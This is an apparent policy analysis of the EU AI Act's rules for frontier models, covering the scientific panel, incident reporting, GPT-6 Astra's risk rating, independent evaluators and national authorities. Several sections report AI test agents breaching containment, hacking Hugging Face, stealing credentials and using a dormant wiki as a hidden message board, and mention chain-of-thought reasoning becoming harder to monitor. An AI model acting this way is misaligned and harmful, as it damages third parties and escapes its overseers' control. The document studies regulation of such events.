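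The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it. Most of them do this work on top of a university job. Members therefore have no financial motive to send alerts, but they may also put the AI Office's questions ahead of their own suspicions.

Public criticism so far seems to concern enforcement in general more than the panel. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Some panel members could do this, but the rules don't give them the access or paid time to do it routinely.

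Walter Quattrociocchi, a panel member from Sapienza University in Rome, described the panel's purpose more broadly to the Italian news site Key4biz, in *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l'AI*. He sees it as a way to use Europe's scientific expertise, and thinks people need to measure how reliable AI systems are before delegating tasks to them. In its Implementing Regulation, the Commission justifies the high bar for alerts by citing the possible consequences for the company concerned. This is reasonable when the panel makes an accusation that could lead to a withdrawal from the market, but less convincing when it only asks the AI Office to look at a model's benchmark scores.

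### The United Nations panel

The UN has a similarly named panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, according to Rudaw. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU panel, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. A UN transcript shows that they presented the UN panel's preliminary report shortly before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

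The UN panel reports on the science to governments and the public. It has no power to alert a regulator, and there is no international AI regulator. But it has reported quickly. In September it presented a report at the UN General Assembly on AI agents and loss of control that covered the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The EU panel held its special meeting on such incidents in October. The EU panel's influence since then has been less visible, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the questions it helped to write.

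## The Hugging Face breach: when an unreleased model falls under the rules

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have to explain to the AI Office go back to July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI models that plan and act on their own through software tools) when some of them began an attack that reached Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. Over a weekend, they took control of a server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and also informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI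 revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

The released model raises few problems, because its provider already had duties under the AI Act. The unreleased one is much harder to place.

### The exclusion for research and testing

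Two provisions keep unreleased models out of the Act. Article 3(63) excludes research models from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market. A model outside the definition can't be classified as having systemic risk, so under these provisions alone, classification would begin at release.

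The duty to notify can begin before a model is trained, and the Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run. These rules would make little sense if the law covered models only after release.

The best way to reconcile these rules is probably to separate the duty to notify from the other duties. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission early, so that it knows about the model in advance. According to recital 97, the providers' obligations apply once the model is on the market. The provider would then have to account for risks over the model's whole lifecycle, including the months of training.

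According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing. The official added that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That exception is harder to find in the text. An attack isn't a commercial supply, so it doesn't place a model on the market. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose to gather data. An attack that OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw doesn't fit that definition. MLex (2026) also finds it unclear how the exemption applies to an escape, and reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to update the Act to cover models in testing.

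The Commission could plausibly argue that breaking into another company is no longer research and so falls outside the exemption. But losing the exemption would not by itself bring the model under Article 55, which applies to providers. A company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market.

### A new version, a planned release and an internal model

Since the Commission treats further training as part of the same model, a new version of a released model keeps the classification, and the Article 55 duties apply to it even while only the company's staff can use it. A version from a fresh pre-training run is a new model, whatever the company calls it. Outsiders often can't tell which kind a new version is. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had released earlier that month.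 The Act still applies to the update if it came from the earlier model's pre-training run. If OpenAI pre-trained it separately, it is probably outside the Act because the release was cancelled.

A provider could object that Article 2(8) exempts its tests of any version that customers can't yet use. The Commission's view of the lifecycle makes this hard to argue, but no court has endorsed that view.

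The Act applies less clearly to a new model that a company intends to sell in the EU. Take the company with the 60-day training run, which has to notify the Commission by 15 February 2027 and finishes training on 23 April. Suppose it plans to release the model in July, and on 10 May agents running on the model break into a hosting company in Lyon. By then, the Commission has known about the model for almost three months. But if the company has no other model on the market, it isn't yet a provider. Read literally, the Act doesn't require it to report the attack, although under the official's reading it would have to. If the company then abandons the release, the model may never be classified as having systemic risk, despite the attack.

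The Act still applies to a model kept in-house if the company's use of it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens every request to a public chatbot is probably essential to that service. One that helps engineers write code or design the next model may not be, and companies are likely to use their strongest models for this work. The legislators knew about the danger, because recital 110 mentions models that train other models as a source of systemic risk.

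The condition about people's rights could help the Commission apply the Act after a breach. If an internal model copies the personal data of people in the EU, its use affects their rights, and the developer can no longer rely on the exception. This seems a firmer basis than the official's reference to the EU market. But the duties would then begin only when the harm occurs, so the developer would not have had to assess the risk beforehand.

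Recital 97 also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could cite this against a developer that doesn't release such a model. However, a recital can't override the definition in Article 3, which excludes research models.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Providers of systemic-risk models must report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, under the provision quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Küsters thinks this duty probably didn't cover the breach, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model is on the market (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). That argument works for the unreleased model but not for the other model OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in Europe (DIGITAL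 SME, *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*).

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), a legal analysis published on Lawfare in October, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The mix of released and unreleased models is one good reason to agree. If the unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI could have argued that it was outside the Act.

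Even for a released model, the incident has to be serious. Article 3(49), quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are undefined or vague. The table applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board.

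| Harm | Hugging Face | The German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Unlikely, since Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and strengthened its systems | None known |
| Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents obtained data about identifiable people | No published evidence |
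| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, if property includes servers and the cost of securing them again | Unlikely |

The best argument for calling the Hugging Face breach serious may be based on fundamental rights, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. HSF Kramer says the duty to report a personal data breach is the same whether or not a human carried out the attack. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that most of the known AI attacks exposed no personal data.

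Fischer and Presta find it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. They cite the Lawfare article for the point that the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but the guidelines aren't binding.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets a clearer standard. Signatories must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI had learned of its model's involvement on 16 July, the deadline would have been 21 July, the day it went public about the breach. A company that hasn't signed could still rely on the narrower definition in the Act.

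OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office but apparently didn't report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. One involved the German wiki, and the other involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers said that in May, OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw in RubyGems. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty to report rather narrowly.

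Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that it did. Both he and Euractiv cite a Commission warning that reporting is "not just a tick-box", but Euractiv's version seems more reliable because it had its own contact with the Commission's spokesperson. Hennis's legal analysis doesn't depend on this point. He finds it hard to fit the wiki into any of the four kinds of harm.

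He also points out that the Code covers "near misses", which the Act doesn't mention. Signatories consider near misses when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss can require them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. A company might therefore have to account for the wiki in its own files without sending the AI Office an incident report. This is a sensible way to learn from small failures, but the regulator may hear about them much later.

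American state laws have a similar gap. Fischer and Presta report that California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from 2027. All three states use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and no escape so far has clearly met it.

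### How the EU learned of the breach

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had announced the day before that its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes the briefings as voluntary.

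Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business site Yicai. His complaint contradicts the officials' account, unless he meant the Parliament and the public. But the Commission can't have known long before everyone else. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, so it had at most five days to warn the Commission before its own announcement.

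Benifei's criticism about the use of powers is also a little unfair, because the Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The bigger weakness is that a provider can't report an incident it doesn't know about, however strict the deadline, and here the victim noticed the attack before the developer did. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face breach. Without that review, the AI Office might never have heard of them.

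### The autumn questions

Euronews reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent both companies information requests. Constantin (2026) repeats the report in *AI must remain under human direction* without having verified it. The topics Henna Virkkunen named that day were security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. The AI Office's August requests to leading developers covered the same topics, so the reports may partly concern the same letters.

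The questions about the incidents were more specific. The European Commission said on 25 November that, with input from the scientific panel, it had asked both companies about:

- every case in which a model breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

The Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article by the news outlet Rapporteur.

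The first question is broader than the duty to report because it covers every breach of containment, whether or not anyone suffered serious harm. It could therefore bring in incidents like the wiki. If the companies answer fully, the AI Office could also learn whether unreleased models were involved. But the companies might refuse to answer for models they consider outside the Act, which would force the Commission to defend its official's interpretation.

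An information request has to set a deadline, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. As of the end of November, neither the deadline nor any reply appeared to be public, and the Commission had announced no finding that either company broke the rules.

### What this means for a capability trigger

Governments might agree to act when an AI model reaches a certain dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The Hugging Face breach shows why they couldn't rely on EU classification to know when that happens. The classification depends on a model being placed on the market, but the capability can appear earlier, during training or testing. In July, outsiders saw what the agents could do before OpenAI had released the stronger of the two models.

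The early notification doesn't solve this, because the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission again when it finds a dangerous ability in testing. A company that never intends to sell the model in the EU, or to use it in a service there, may not have to notify the Commission at all.

The rules would work better if they applied to a model from the start of training, whether or not the company plans to release it. Companies already estimate their compute in advance, so governments could require tests during development for any model expected to pass a threshold. The main objection is that the EU deliberately exempted research to avoid burdening people who only want to experiment. A high threshold would mostly address this, since few universities can afford a training run that large.

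Such a rule would also need someone to watch the tests while they run. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers but learned of the attack from the victim.

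## GPT-6 Astra: who decides how dangerous a classified model is

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. Two days later, it began releasing the model with its most advanced hacking abilities blocked.

The AI Act has no levels within the systemic-risk class, so Astra has the same status as a mediocre model that has passed 10^25 FLOP. The Act also doesn't specify how good at hacking a model has to be before its provider must hold it back. The provider mostly makes that judgement itself, using the method in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

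### The September release

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Astra went first to business users in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow. Both versions block the most advanced cyber capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra helps with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but doesn't create exploits, programs that take advantage of them. Trusted Daybreak users will eventually be able to do more. OpenAI also says it trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

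OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the Act requires, states that the company's Irish subsidiary placed the model on the EU market on 3 September. It doesn't mention training compute, but it states that OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. By the Commission's formula, training a dense model with about 170 billion parameters on that much text would be enough to pass the threshold. Astra is probably larger, and its capabilities would qualify it anyway, so there is little doubt that it belongs to the class.

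### OpenAI's risk tiers

A provider's safety framework has to cover at least four risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The risk tiers for each of these must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The provider also describes in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier.

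OpenAI has published a summary of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers no more help than public sources do, or some technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

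The "Critical" label comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older internal policy, rather than from these tiers. OpenAI still calls that policy the foundation of its approach and wrote the newer document to satisfy EU and Californian law. The 2025 version of the older policy defines Critical in almost the same words as Tier 3, so Astra is presumably a Tier 3 model, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have said so.

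If the model is at Tier 3 for cyberattacks, OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier, because the Code requires a tier that the model hasn't reached and Tier 3 is the top of OpenAI's published scale. OpenAI may have done so in the full framework, which only the AI Office receives.

The published framework also has a gap on harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and lists no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it. But the Code allows a provider to replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside its list of four, and harmful manipulation is on that list.

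### Forecasts

The provider also has to estimate in the framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider has to explain its assumptions.

If OpenAI's earlier models were in Tier 2, its framework should have contained a forecast for Tier 3 before Astra existed. The published section on tiers gives no dates, which is allowed because providers may remove sensitive commercial information from the public version. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether the company anticipated Astra. A forecast for cyberattacks would be most useful at this point, but the framework has no fourth tier to forecast.

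The AI Office probably needs these estimates. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of this chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier AI developments. They wanted a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. Without a foresight unit, the office has to rely on the companies' own forecasts for much of its advance warning.

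### The decision to go ahead

Under the Code, a provider may release a model in a high tier if it considers the risk acceptable with safeguards in place. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get around safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

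Blocking Astra's hacking features should therefore affect whether the risk is acceptable, but not its tier. The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The provider has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. This is sensible because a thief who copied the model could remove the safeguards.

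The people who take part in the decision may all work for the provider, although the Code bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from also running research or product development. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report for the European Commission, includes a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company consults outside experts "as available and appropriate". Providers must also state whether governments influence the decision, and they may answer that none do.

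OpenAI will face a similar decision when it unblocks Astra's advanced features for trusted users. If that materially changes what the model can do for them, the company has to repeat the full assessment and update its report before making the change. This second decision could matter more than the first, because unblocking the features would give people outside the company the abilities that led to the Critical rating.

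### What the AI Office sees, and when

The AI Office doesn't approve anything before release. It doesn't sign off the tiers, the test results or the decision to go ahead. The provider sends it documents, and the most important one, the model report, can arrive on the day of the release or even later. This table applies the Code's time limits to Astra:

| Document | Time limit | Latest date for Astra |
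|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The provider adopts it at least two weeks before release and shares it within five business days | Adopted by 20 August, shared by 27 August |
| Model report | By the time of release | 3 September |
| Full model report after an agreed delay | 15 business days after release | 24 September |
| Regular update for the most capable models | At least every six months | Early March 2027 |

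A provider can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider also has to send an interim report straight away, with its reasons for accepting the risk and any major changes in the risks that the AI Office should know about.

In the full model report, the provider has to justify why the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which it would no longer be. The report also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a general description of how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. A regulator with enough staff could check much of the provider's reasoning from the report, but only after customers had started using the model.

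*GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The Code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of what belongs in a model report. If OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office knew about this by early September. The Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem in November, so it may have found their explanations inadequate.

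As of the end of November 2026, no notification, model report or AI Office statement on Astra's release appears to have been published. The restrictions on hacking apply to everyone, and no condition specific to the EU appears to be public. OpenAI gives the same date for the EU market as for the general release, so there doesn't seem to have been a European delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the release had taken longer than hoped, but nothing public connects this with the EU.

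The American government did some review before the release, according to Constantin. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that it asked for no changes. The review is voluntary and expressly not a form of clearance. Constantin points out that the Commission can evaluate a model itself only once the model is on the market.

Before August 2026, the Commission couldn't force companies to give it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although British law gives it no power to demand access to a model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that the EU had got access to Anthropic's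 strongest model. So the EU was testing, or at best had just begun testing, the previous generation of models when OpenAI released Astra.

### Independent evaluators

The Code's main check on a provider's judgement is a requirement to have qualified outsiders test the model too. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** The provider can skip outside testing for a risk if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been through the process, or that was on the market before the Code.
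- **Nobody suitable is available.** The provider looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. It then has to treat the missing test as an additional uncertainty.

OpenAI could hardly use the first exception for Astra's cyberattack risk, because Astra did far better than the company's previous model on two tests of exploiting software flaws. Android Central reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The second exception is easier to abuse, since few organisations can test a model like this and the provider decides who is qualified. But the provider has to justify in its model report why it used an exception or chose a particular evaluator.

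After release, the provider also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

According to OpenAI's summary, some of Astra's training data dates from as late as 6 August, so outside evaluators had at most four weeks with the finished model before its release. They could have tested earlier versions, and the Code requires the provider to run lighter tests during development. But four weeks is a short time to find out whether a model can break into well-protected systems, particularly if evaluators have to build new tests because the model gets full marks on the old ones.

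The AI Office has begun to define what a qualified evaluator is. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, released with the workshop report on 21 October, describes the proposal. The office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence. Evaluators would need to know the field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be skilled at testing models. The provider could have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

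Financial independence is the hardest kind to judge because the provider usually pays for the test. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from OpenAI may not survive publishing unfavorable results, whereas one that earns 5% can. Participants suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence, and some raised concerns about the proposal. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change, so a provider can't yet check whether its evaluator would pass.

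On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to a second workshop, planned for January 2027, on embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent outsiders are given employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Evaluators could then follow a model throughout its development, which would address the four-week problem. They might also see models that the provider never releases, which the EU's rules cover poorly.

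The call leaves most practical questions open, including whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, who should settle disputes about the scope of their work, on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their reports, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. Keeping evaluators independent is likely to be harder, because people who spend a year in a company's offices may come to share its views. The AI Office mentions cooling-off periods and rotating staff as possible safeguards, and auditors of company accounts face similar rules.

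The call would not oblige providers to accept embedded evaluators. But the Code requires providers to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, so if embedded evaluation became established practice, a signatory might find it hard to justify not using it.

### Levels with similar names

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its level for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its level for help with new ones. OpenAI's framework also has numbered levels for this risk, but the numbers don't match:

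| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Adds little to public sources, or gives experts minor help | Tier 1 | Below CB-1 |
| Helps people with basic training to make known weapons | Tier 2 | CB-1 |
| Helps experts to make new and more dangerous ones | Tier 3 | CB-2 |

Someone who read that one company's model was at level 2 and the other's at level 1 might think the first was more dangerous, even though both companies had found roughly the same thing.

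The rows of this table are only approximate. A model also reaches OpenAI's Tier 3 if it can make a regulated biological agent from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. The agent could be one that scientists have known for decades, so the same model might not reach CB-2. OpenAI measures the help that a Tier 2 model gives against the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's tools as its baseline would measure less help.

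Companies can also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI says it has sometimes counted a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even though it had no direct evidence. Another company with the same definition and test results could wait for proof and report a lower level.

The Code uses "critical" in another sense, as an example of a score for estimated risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm, whereas OpenAI's Critical describes what a model can do. A company could therefore rate a model Critical and still call its risk moderate if it trusted its safeguards.

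### Should providers set their own tiers?

The provider knows the most about its model. It has the version without safeguards, the full training history and the engineers who built it, and it can start testing months before anyone outside knows the model exists. An official who had to define the tiers would still need much of this information from the provider.

Providers can also react faster than legislators. OpenAI could add a fourth cyber tier within weeks. The Act's compute threshold hasn't changed since 2023, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it only about every two years.

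CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out an advantage of the Code's approach. Providers choose how much risk they accept, but they have to commit to their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release to get a particular model through. This does constrain providers, but less than it seems to, because they can update their frameworks whenever they consider it appropriate, as long as they record what changed and why and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A provider could raise a tier in June and release a model in July. The AI Office would see the change, but customers and competitors might not.

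OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it decides whether Astra is too dangerous to sell and also earns the money from selling it. Its rating of Astra is some evidence against the worst version of this concern, since it put the model at the top of its own scale and blocked features that customers would have paid for. But a Critical rating also advertises a very capable model, and OpenAI gave the rating together with a plan to release the model anyway. Stronger evidence would be a rating that kept a finished model off the market for months.

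The lack of a common measure seems the more serious weakness, because it would remain even if every company were honest. The AI Office could receive a dozen careful model reports and still not know which model is the most dangerous in a given field. It could ask scored evaluators to run the same tests on every model in the class. The results would then be comparable, and each company could keep its own tiers. The AI Office would need people to read the results, and evaluators would have to keep the tests secret so that companies couldn't train for them.

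## National authorities and the AI Board

Providers send their model reports to the AI Office, not to national regulators. Every member state must have authorities that check AI products, and some also have institutes that can test models themselves. But none of these bodies can classify a model as having systemic risk or overrule a Commission decision that a model doesn't belong in that class.

### Why only the Commission classifies models

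Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office. If 27 national authorities applied Article 51 separately, they could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The Commission's exclusive power covers only the AI Act's own rules on models. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the general provisions that leave laws on data protection, consumer protection and product safety in place. The Act also doesn't affect member states' responsibility for national security. A government can therefore keep a model off its ministries' computers without asking the Commission. It would have much more trouble banning a model from its whole market over systemic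 risk, because the Act already makes the Commission responsible for that.

### How a national concern reaches the Commission

Suppose a German firm sells a tool, built on DeepSeek-V3, that ranks job applicants. Recruitment tools are "high-risk" systems, so a German market surveillance authority supervises the firm, while the Commission supervises DeepSeek as the model's provider. If the authority suspects that the tool discriminates, the cause may lie in the model, which the authority can't regulate.

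The Act provides several ways to pass on such concerns, but few of them oblige the Commission to do anything:

| Step | Article | What the Commission must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model | 75(3) | Enforce access and hand over what it considers relevant | 30 days |
| An authority suspects that a system supervised by the AI Office breaks the Act | 75(2a) | Take "utmost account" of the request, then say whether it will act, or why not | Four months |
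| An authority asks the Commission to use its powers over a model | 88(2) | Nothing specific | None |
| A company that builds on a model complains about the model's provider | 89(2) | Nothing specific | None |
| The AI Board gives an opinion on a qualified alert | 66 | Nothing specific | None |

Article 75(3) is the strongest of these for models. The German authority first has to make "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself, for example by asking the firm and DeepSeek. The AI Office then has to help, but it decides what is relevant, and the information is meant for judging the recruitment tool, not the model. The authority also can't make much use of this route yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027.

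Under Article 88(2), an authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over models, such as information requests and evaluations, where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Designation isn't one of these powers because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act. The German authority could ask the Commission to request information from DeepSeek, but it has no formal way to request a designation. It could still send its evidence informally, and the Commission could then designate the model on its own initiative.

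The firm may have a better chance of being heard than its regulator, because it knows how the model behaves in its product. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint from the firm can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. The firm has to explain why it qualifies and sign the form, so it can't complain anonymously about a supplier it depends on. Members of the public can't use this channel. Their separate complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The AI Office can forward the public's complaints to a national authority.

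Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, and that authority must immediately notify the Commission. The Commission could learn this way that several products built on the same model had failed, but it would not be obliged to reopen the model's classification.

### The systems that moved to the AI Office

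The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system whose provider had also developed the underlying model, such as a model company's own chatbot, but didn't clearly exclude national authorities from doing so. The division of work between them was still one of five open political topics before the negotiators met on 28 April 2026, according to a Council paper published by Table.Media (2026).

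The final text is in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider or the same corporate group;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act.

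National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group. These are systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Other companies that use a system also remain under national supervision. If a German employer screens applicants with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a German authority supervises the employer.

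This matters for models because most people use them through the developer's own product. An authority that investigated ChatGPT or the DeepSeek app under the Act would have learned something about the models behind them. Now it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request that sets out the facts and the provisions it thinks the company broke. The four-month limit applies only to the AI Office's first answer, not to the investigation.

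Under the new rules, if a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office causes a serious incident, the provider reports it to the AI Office, which promptly informs the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a company has its European base in Dublin, the AI Office informs the Irish authority, even if the incident happened in a French school. The French authority may hear of it from its Irish colleagues or from the school, but this provision doesn't require anyone to tell it.

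National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections, and can carry out an inspection on its behalf if it asks. The Office can also appoint national experts to its investigations if their employer agrees. Before the Office restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the authorities of the markets concerned, but they can't veto the decision.

The transfer may also help the AI Office check claims about models. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU when it investigates a system, but its powers over models in Articles 91 to 93 do not include such inspections. It may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act, which presumably include the rules on models. The Office could therefore learn from records found during a chatbot investigation that the company had understated its training compute, though most training records are probably outside the EU.

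### The AI Board

The AI Board is the only EU body in which all member states can discuss a particular model under the Act. It has one representative per country, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda.

Under the provision reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 66 AI Act*, the Board's tasks include giving the Commission opinions on the scientific panel's alerts and receiving member states' opinions on them. The AI Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert, consult it before an evaluation, and tell it about any measures it takes. The Commission does not have to follow the Board's advice in any of these cases.

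The timing of Board meetings further weakens this advice. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026 and expects to hold the next in early March, Uuk reports. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, so if the panel sent one in January, the Board would have to give its opinion in writing or call an extra meeting. The Board's leadership may become more stable, however. Ireland chaired the November meeting as the current holder of the EU Council's rotating presidency, but under new rules of procedure the members will elect a chair for two years.

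The Board has no equivalent role when a provider notifies the Commission of a model. Articles 51 and 52 don't require the Commission to tell the Board about a notification, a rebuttal or a designation. A government could learn that a model is classified as having systemic risk from the public list, once the Commission publishes it.

The Board has had more influence on general rules. According to the European Commission, it and the Board confirmed on 1 August 2025 that the Code of Practice was adequate for showing compliance. Through the Council, member states can also block a delegated act that would change the compute threshold, or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but they can't vote on whether a particular model meets the threshold.

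### How ready the member states are

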